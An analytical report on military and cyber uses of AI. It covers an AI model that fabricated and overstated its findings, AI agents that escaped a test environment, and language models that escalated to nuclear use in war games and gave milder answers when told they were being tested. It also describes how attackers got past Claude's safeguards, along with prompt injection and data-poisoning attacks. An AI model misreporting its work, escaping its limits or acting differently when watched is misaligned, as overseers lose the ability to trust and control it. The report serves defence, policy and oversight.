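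Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The operators got round Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Breaking Defense's *Artificial intelligence is everywhere* (2025) points out that they used a commercial product that anyone with a credit card could buy.

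Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, who had to check its results. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The 80 to 90 percent figure also measures only effort, and the few minutes in which a person chose a target or dropped a false lead may have mattered more than hours of scanning.

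Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods fit Russian state espionage and which targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and armed forces. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. AI agents rebuilt the group's malicious software whenever security products recognised it, and the operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. An army that has an enemy drone's vision software can test camouflage nets and paint against it away from the battlefield until the software no longer recognises a tank.

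Google's reports show how quickly attackers are removing people from cyber operations. In September 2026 the company had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By mid-November it had found one that analysed new patches to identify the flaws they fixed, then attacked systems that had not installed them. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites as targets, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks With No Human* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese spies are testing similar tools. The tools are fast but easy to notice, and much of the AI-written attack code does not work.

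Both companies mainly see activity on their own services and at their customers, and both sell AI for defence. Their case studies are good evidence that such attacks occur, but not of how common the attacks are. A careful state agency would run its own model on its own computers, where no company could observe it.

### Attribution, spread and speed

Governments need to identify an attacker before they respond, or they may retaliate against the wrong country. AI makes identification harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was responsible, but Anthropic no longer considers that reliable. In one of its cases, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments. Their AI agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month, and the group also collected public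 US military documents. This looks like work for a state, yet the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. Other attackers run their AI on stolen accounts, so the evidence points first to the account's owner.

An attack can also spread beyond its target, because a military supplier may share a software provider with hospitals and banks. Anthropic reports that criminals who broke into one such provider took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An AI agent increases the danger if it treats any connected system as a way to reach its goal. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environment and got into parts of another company's systems. Instructions alone are therefore a weak boundary, and operators also need technical limits on which addresses an agent can reach and a way to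 stop it that does not depend on the agent.

AI agents can act much faster than people can approve their actions. At three actions a second, an agent completes 1,800 in the ten minutes an officer spends reading a request. The Chinese group dealt with this by approving whole phases instead of single actions, which keeps the agent fast but leaves it free to do something unexpected within a phase. In a military operation, an agent could mistakenly shut down a power station that the commander only meant to observe.

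### Attacks on AI systems

An enemy may try to make an army's AI give wrong answers by poisoning its training data. Suppose someone adds 500 images to a collection of 5 million, each showing a tank with a certain painted mark and the label "truck". A model trained on them may learn that the mark means "truck" and still do well in ordinary tests, because no test image carries the mark. Inspectors who check 10,000 images at random have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of the 500, and they need to check about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. It takes less work to record where every image came from and who labelled it, so that engineers can examine unusual sources closely and remove everything from a source they no longer trust.

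An intruder can also alter the finished model or the software around it. Developers can protect a model file with a digital signature, so that a drone or server will not load the file if even a single number in it has changed. But the signature only proves that the file was signed with the developer's key and has not changed since, so it does not help if the training data were already poisoned or the intruder has the key.

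The software around an AI model needs the same protection as the model. North Korean hackers altered a settings file so that an AI coding tool fetched malicious software when it started, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Checking the model's signature would not have detected this, because the model had not changed.

Language models are vulnerable to hidden instructions because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell the two apart. An enemy could plant a document that tells any AI summarising it to leave out a certain place, and an intelligence officer would then read a fluent summary that omitted it. Anthropic describes a criminal who hid instructions in material processed by an AI company's automated test system, which then disclosed its passwords, including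 keys to several AI providers' models. Text can also disable a defence, and ynet's *גוגל* reports that criminals planted forbidden topics in malicious code to make AI scanners refuse to inspect it.

Filters catch some hidden instructions, but attackers can keep rewording them until one gets through. It is safer to assume that a model will sometimes follow a hidden instruction and to limit what it can then do. An agent that reads captured documents should have no passwords and no way to send messages, and a person should approve any action it proposes. These limits make the agent less useful, since much of its value comes from combining information from many sources and acting on it. Officers who want to save time will press to give it wider access.

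### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

A defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose an attacker's AI has a 1 percent chance each week of finding any given flaw in the backlog of 900. If defenders repair 40 a week in random order, the attacker finds about 94 flaws before they are repaired. Doubling the repair rate cuts this to about 49, but one may be enough for the attacker. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is also somewhat better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them.

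Defenders also have advantages. They can search their own source code, which outsiders often cannot see, and selected defenders have received the most capable models first. Repairing a flaw removes it for every attacker. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, the number of flaws should eventually fall, and Anthropic hopes for a "permanent advantage for defenders". Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells the tools for this work, and the patching figures so far are discouraging, but the reasoning is sound for actively maintained software.

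IT-Administrator reports that the number of published flaws nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attackers' use of previously unknown flaws rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, but jumped to 22 in August. Most intruders still use stolen passwords or flaws that already have a patch. How quickly defenders install patches may therefore matter more than who has the better model for finding flaws. Four days after two flaws in a print-server program became known, a campaign that probably used AI began attacking hundreds of organisations.

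For now, AI probably helps attackers more when an organisation takes months to install a patch, and defenders more when the same team can repair, test and update its software within days. Armed forces have networks of both kinds. They can also limit the damage from a single break-in by dividing a network into sections and checking users' identity at each boundary. This is part of the US Air Force's plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*.

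Armed forces that attack as well as defend must also choose whether to have a software flaw fixed or keep it secret to use against an enemy. If Cyber Command keeps a flaw secret, American systems that run the same software stay exposed to it. Secrecy is riskier than it used to be, because another country's AI model may find within a week a flaw that could once have gone unnoticed for 27 years.

### Why old weapons benefit slowly

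Compiled software in defence systems, power grids and transport contains many memory errors of the kind that AI has become good at finding and exploiting, according to TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans*. An executive at a company that sells protection against such errors wrote the article, but the concern is reasonable for decades-old code. An army may not have the source code for a weapon it operates, or the right to change it. Attackers don't necessarily need the source code, since the Chinese-speaking group's agents found flaws in network equipment by analysing the compiled programs.

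Even when the code is available, finding and writing a repair is a small part of the delay. Serious flaws take about two weeks to patch on average, Business Standard reports. Suppose a navy then needs six months to test and approve the new software for a warship, and the ship comes into port for installation a year after that. The whole process would take about 80 weeks, and an AI model that wrote the patch in 45 minutes would shorten it to about 78.

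AI could save more time by helping with the tests, or by proving that a repair leaves certain functions unchanged. Somebody must still test the repaired software on the actual hardware, and a whole class of ships may share one test rig. An old processor may have too little memory for the repaired software.

Until a repair is possible, engineers can place a newer device between the weapon and the network to block messages that the old software cannot handle safely. They can also disconnect the weapon from networks it doesn't need. Attackers may still be able to reach it through the laptops that technicians plug in for maintenance, since these have usually been connected to other systems recently.

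## Human decisions under time pressure

In targeting and planning, as in cyber operations, software can make proposals faster than people can check them. If software proposed 1,000 targets in 24 hours and each needed 30 minutes of review, the reviews would take 500 hours. Finishing them in the same 24 hours would require about 21 people working nonstop, or 63 working eight-hour shifts. One person working all 24 hours would have about 86 seconds per target. This example is hypothetical and does not describe how any campaign reviewed its targets.

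Proposals rarely arrive evenly. If half of them came in the first three hours, the 21 reviewers would finish 126 in that time, and a target at the back of the queue would then wait about nine hours. Headquarters staff facing such a backlog will be tempted to shorten the reviews. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) mentions a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At 30 minutes per review, that rate would occupy 500 reviewers continuously.

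### When a human check adds little

Having enough reviewers helps only if they catch the software's mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 percent of its proposals, and a reviewer misjudges 10 percent of the proposals, independently of the software's errors. Of every 1,000 proposals, 100 are then wrong, and the reviewer approves 10 of those. If he instead accepts 80 percent of the software's errors, he approves 80 wrong proposals in the same 500 hours of work.

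Overall accuracy is as misleading for reviewers as it is for classifiers. The independent reviewer rejects 90 of the 100 wrong proposals but also 90 of the 900 sound ones, so he is right 90 percent of the time. A reviewer who approves every sound proposal and 80 of the wrong ones is right 92 percent of the time. A commander who ranks reviewers by accuracy would therefore prefer the one who lets eight times as many wrong targets through. The commander needs to know what share of the software's errors each reviewer catches.

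### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

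The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the Aegis combat system on the US cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Teaching crews to distrust their machines, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have saved the airliner.

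### Experiments with soldiers and others

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries relied too much or too little on AI advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most.

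In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Across all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of civilians followed it, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences.

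Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, roughly the number in which they would have received any AI advice, so it seems to include many rounds where the advice confirmed an answer they had already given.

The cadets did better than the civilians on a test in which no lives were at stake. It is hard to say why, because the cadets knew more about AI, had military training and took the test three years later.

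*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real targeting by using a replica of an AI system for military targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). This seems to contradict the intelligence officers who described 20-second checks of Lavender's targets, but both could be right, because participants in an experiment do not have a commander demanding more targets. Aversion also does not prove good judgement, since a reviewer who rejected proposals at random would look averse too.

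Other professionals have followed wrong advice far more often than the cadets did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

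*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which participants identified enemies and civilians and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, and it lowered their accuracy by about 20 percent. Participants were less willing to change a judgement from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

In a simulated search for undersea threats, automatic cues did not improve alert operators' detection, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. Tired operators with cues detected threats no worse than alert operators, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A reviewer tired from a long shift may therefore be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

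### Battle plans in seconds

Armed forces also use AI to write courses of action, which are possible plans for a mission. Staff analyse the mission, develop several courses of action and test them in war games or simulations, and the commander chooses one. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy keeps most evaluations of such AI planning software from the public. But the US Air Force has published some results from its DASH trials, which it ran in Las Vegas in 2025.

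For the second trial, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone and was about as accurate. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds and the staff three in about 16 minutes, but he cautioned that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports.

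By Claude's figures, the software needed 0.8 seconds per plan and the staff needed 320, so the software was 400 times as fast. Checking the plans takes away much of that advantage. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If an officer needed two minutes to look for a subtle error in each, checking 6,000 would take 200 hours. In practice officers would read only the few at the top of the list, so how the software ranks its plans matters a great deal.

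The third trial involved more complex plans, and the software did better. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tools' plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. These figures compare the best software with ordinary human performance. People also had to add the weather by hand because of limits in the simulation, so the trial was a weak test of the kind of error Claude had described. Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that another exercise in the series, on combining Air Force and Space Force battle management, had ended by September 2026.

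If flaws occur independently, three human plans that each have a 48 percent chance of working leave a 14 percent chance that none works. Ten plans that each have a 97 percent chance almost certainly include a good one, but about a quarter of the time they also include a bad one. The officer's main task then changes from inventing a workable plan to spotting the rare flawed one. People tend to be bad at this. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which participants made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

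### Language models in crisis games

Commanders may also ask a language model how to respond to an enemy's move. Researchers have studied what models recommend by having them play national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study that Stanford HAI summarises, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, though those models are now long out of date.

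In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Full nuclear war occurred three times, twice because the simulation's random accidents escalated a lesser nuclear choice. No model made a concession, even when losing.

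Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games and won three-quarters of those with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features may have contributed. Still, a staff that tests a model only on questions without time pressure could misjudge how it will advise them in an emergency.

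*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less escalation. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

Part of the gap comes from differences in what was measured. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. Even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in almost half of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scenarios and from models reacting to each other's escalation, which can't be measured with single questions.

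Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asks once might therefore get a recommendation that the same model would contradict if asked again. Models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the two countries' real policies differ.

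Small changes in a prompt can have large effects on a language model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the greatest influence on 17 models before the sentence was added, while civilian casualties had the greatest influence on 12 afterward. A model that looks restrained in a safety test may therefore give a commander different advice in use.

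A model's answer can depend on how a question is framed and which language is used. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models in that study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

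These games are evidence of how models behave, not of how human leaders would. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that military war games exist mainly to study human judgement. They suspect that models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. They would use models to prepare scenarios, suggest an enemy's possible responses and analyse players' notes afterwards, while people make the decisions. None of the games gave a model's recommendation to a human commander, so they also don't show what a staff would do with a model's advice.

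Before relying on a model's recommendation, a staff can take a few seconds to ask the same question five times, reorder the options and remove any mention of a deadline. If the answers differ, the recommendation may be unreliable, but consistent answers can also be wrong. For example, Gemini was the most consistent model on Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

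### Which remedies have evidence

The best-supported remedy is to make reviewers check the evidence themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs encourage people to question and independently verify a machine's output. In targeting, the software could show an analyst a recent image and have the analyst identify the building before it displays its own label. Answering first may be one reason the cadets resisted advice better than the radiologists. It doesn't fully protect people, however, because participants in the robot simulations had also made their own choice first.

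Information about the software's reliability has helped some reviewers. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the software advising them had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Civilians of the same age responded almost identically in both cases. Confidence scores are therefore likely to work only if reviewers are trained and the scores are well calibrated.

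Explanations are riskier. They made the Israeli personnel less averse to the software, which helps when the software is right. But Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Researchers should therefore measure whether an explanation helps people reject wrong advice, as well as whether it makes them accept more advice.

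The other remedies are supported more by reasoning than by trials with soldiers. Requiring a written reason for each approval could make reviewers look harder, but a hurried reviewer can copy the software's explanation. It is harder to fake an answer to a specific question, such as when the newest image was taken and what it shows. If answering such questions took three minutes per target, it would add 50 hours of work to the 1,000 reviews.

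A second review of every target would double the number of reviewers needed at any moment to 42. A second review catches few errors unless the second reviewer uses different sources and does not see the first reviewer's decision. A headquarters that cannot find 42 reviewers could reserve second reviews for strikes in towns.

Supervisors can test whether any of this works by mixing proposals they know to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve. Adding 20 to the 1,000 adds ten hours of review. If reviewers approve 16 of the 20, the true approval rate for such errors is probably between 56 and 94 percent, and the commander knows that the check is failing. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when the software is nearly always right. But the software must reliably stop planted errors from reaching a weapon crew, and the result will be too optimistic if they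 are easier to recognise than real mistakes.

Supervisors also need to learn from real mistakes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military units appoint an officer to record flaws in AI systems and errors by their users, much as the services already record accidents.

A slower default is sensible for acts that cannot be undone. If no reviewer responds in time, the strike does not go ahead, and the software might not offer an approval button until someone has opened the latest image. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that such friction gives people room to verify information, doubt it and assess legality. However, a default that prevents wrongful strikes also delays necessary ones.

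### When delay kills

Some decisions leave almost no time for review. The Pentagon wants software for tracking space and missile threats that displays new data within five seconds, and ideally two, according to ExecutiveGov. If a crew spent 20 minutes checking whether an incoming missile was real, the missile would hit before they finished. For such cases, commanders have to set and test rules in advance for what the crew or the software may shoot at.

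Most strikes allow more time, and a headquarters can estimate the risk of taking it. Suppose a suspected missile launcher has a 10 percent chance of firing in the next 20 minutes, and its missile would kill five people on average. Waiting 20 minutes to check the target would then lead to 0.5 deaths on average. Suppose also that 2 percent of such targets are something else, that striking one of those would kill 20 civilians, and that the check catches 90 percent of these mistakes. The check would then prevent only 0.36 deaths on average, so the headquarters should strike without it.

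A five-minute check would do better than either choice. The delay would lose about 0.13 lives on average, fewer than a longer review would, because the launcher has less time to fire. If the check catches only half of the mistakes, it still saves 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the options shouldn't be limited to review or no review. A quick look at one more source can be worthwhile even against a dangerous target if it catches a good share of the errors.

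When a building poses no immediate threat, waiting 20 minutes does little harm, so the full check is clearly better. Analysts can also do much of the checking before a war, when there is no rush. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former US intelligence analyst who alleges that target records went years without review, although internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. An out-of-date record of this kind preceded the strike on the school in Minab. The former analyst estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If there were 300,000, spending 30 minutes comparing each one with a recent image every five years would require about 19 full-time analysts.

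## Law, rules and accountability

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs whom and what armed forces may attack and what care they owe civilians. An army that strikes from a target record nobody has checked for years may be breaking this law as well as its own procedures. The law has no special rules for AI, and its duties fall on people and states, not software. Its main text is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, though it accepts many of the protocol's rules as binding custom.

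### Four duties and one missile launcher

Suppose an army wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher that travels on a road past a village. It could use software that marks a vehicle in a drone's video and recommends a strike, or it could send an autonomous drone to search ten kilometres of the road and attack any launcher it finds.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. With the recommendation software, an analyst looks at the marked vehicle and judges whether it is a launcher or a crane. Nobody checks what the autonomous drone detects, so the commander must decide before launch whether its detector is reliable enough for that road. In the earlier classifier example, about two-thirds of the flags were wrong. The law sets no maximum error rate, but a commander who knew the drone's detector was wrong that often and launched anyway could hardly claim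 to have directed the attack at launchers.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. Software can estimate how many people are near the marked vehicle, but the commander has to weigh the harm against the advantage. If the drone is autonomous, the commander has to do this in advance, for every moment at which the drone might strike. If buses use the road at random times, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one passes is 15 percent during a ten-minute search and 86 percent during a two-hour one. Shortening the search may therefore protect bus passengers more than improving the detector would.

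Planners must take precautions to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. An analyst can check an AI system's target recommendation against a newer image, but nobody can call off a drone that has lost its radio link, so the commander has to build the precautions into the plan.

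What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if very fast targeting becomes normal, lawyers will judge commanders by that pace and excuse more civilian deaths as reasonable mistakes. But targeting software could also make the duty stricter. If it finds last week's satellite image in seconds, a commander can no longer argue there was no time to look at it.

The fourth duty is to review new weapons. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and the United States carries out similar reviews under its own rules. The autonomous drone clearly needs a review. For the missile, reviewing only the weapon would leave out the recommendation software that helped to pick the target. That software is not a weapon, but lawyers can argue that choosing targets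 with it is a method of warfare.

### Reviewing a weapon whose software changes monthly

A single legal review covers only the version of the software that was reviewed. Suppose a drone's detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of civilian objects when lawyers approve it, and each monthly update raises that rate by a tenth. No single update looks important, but after a year the rate has more than tripled. Among 9,900 civilian objects, the detector would then flag about 31 instead of 10. Reviewers can catch this by comparing each update with the version they approved, not with last month's.

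A full legal review of every update would take relatively few lawyers. Fifty weapons with monthly updates would need 600 reviews a year, which about 14 lawyers could do if each review took five working days. Fresh test results would be much harder to get, and the lawyers would need them each month because they cannot tell from a neural network's parameters whether it will attack a bus.

They could instead approve a range, as engineers do for the settings of a metal printer. For example, the detector might have to stay below a fixed false-alarm rate on withheld images of buses and farm vehicles, and the unit might use it only in specified kinds of terrain. Updates within these limits could go out at once, and other updates would go back to the lawyers. Terrain limits are necessary because even unchanged software can become unlawful to use when a unit moves from a desert to a town.

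The Pentagon is trying to make some reviews faster. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth set a target of ten days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, counted from when the lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The limit on repeat reviews is reasonable for a jammer. But if an interceptor's learned detector is retrained and someone decides that this is not a "material change", the services may not repeat the safety review for the new version. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, which makes approval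 the easier choice.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define. The weapons must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off the attack or seek input from an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop"; the same is true of the 2023 version.

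An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. They check, among other things, the design, the test evidence, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the legal review. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

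Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people
- similar supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

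A drone that chases a truck its pilot has marked is therefore exempt from both approvals, and so is a supervised interceptor that protects a base from Shahed drones. A drone that searches a supply road for trucks on its own needs both. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an AI agent that attacks a power station's network, and it appears not to cover recommendation software such as Maven.

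The limits of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons are unclear. A "particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific target group, but a general type of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, they are arguably choosing targets themselves, without the approvals an autonomous weapon needs.

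The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the four officials who take part in it requests a waiver. The directive sets no time limit for a waiver and does not define "urgent". Its separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of such weapons.

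In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered in June 2026 that the 2023 text be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but there appears to be no newer public version. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties when they use AI. That clause does not mention foreign civilians in a war zone, but the law of armed conflict protects them.

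Other policy is moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which now envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements may be accurate, since the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems in the doctrine.

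### What Congress has passed and what is pending

Congress sets much of US defence policy in an annual authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, so the defence committees should learn of an update even if the public does not. The 2025 act requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the common framework for assessing AI models.

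The most detailed proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027. It would write the directive's review process into law and require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository. The bill would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

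Writing the directive into law would put it beyond the reach of Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board. But the requirement that operators be able to stop a weapon conflicts with the main military reason for autonomy, which is to keep weapons working when jamming cuts the radio link. A drone could comply by breaking off its attack when it loses contact, but then jamming would protect the target. The committee also assigns the Pentagon's test office to check these weapons, in the same year that the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

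None of this was law in early December. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). On 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, published after 3 December, describes support for the Autonomous Warfare Command in the bill as doubtful. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's AI rules are largely based, is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). These rules may therefore have a better chance of becoming law if the bill slips into next year.

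### Rules in Europe

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. A military drone's target detector, for example, is subject only to national and international law. If a defence ministry lends its detection software to the police for ordinary policing, however, the act can apply to that use.

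The British Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set before launch. The wording is about as flexible as the American phrase on human judgement. An officer could not use either to decide whether two hours is too long for a weapon to search the road past the village.

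### The Geneva decision and the US–China statements

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to have a group of government experts draw up an international instrument within two years. The experts may recommend making it a binding protocol, but they have no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

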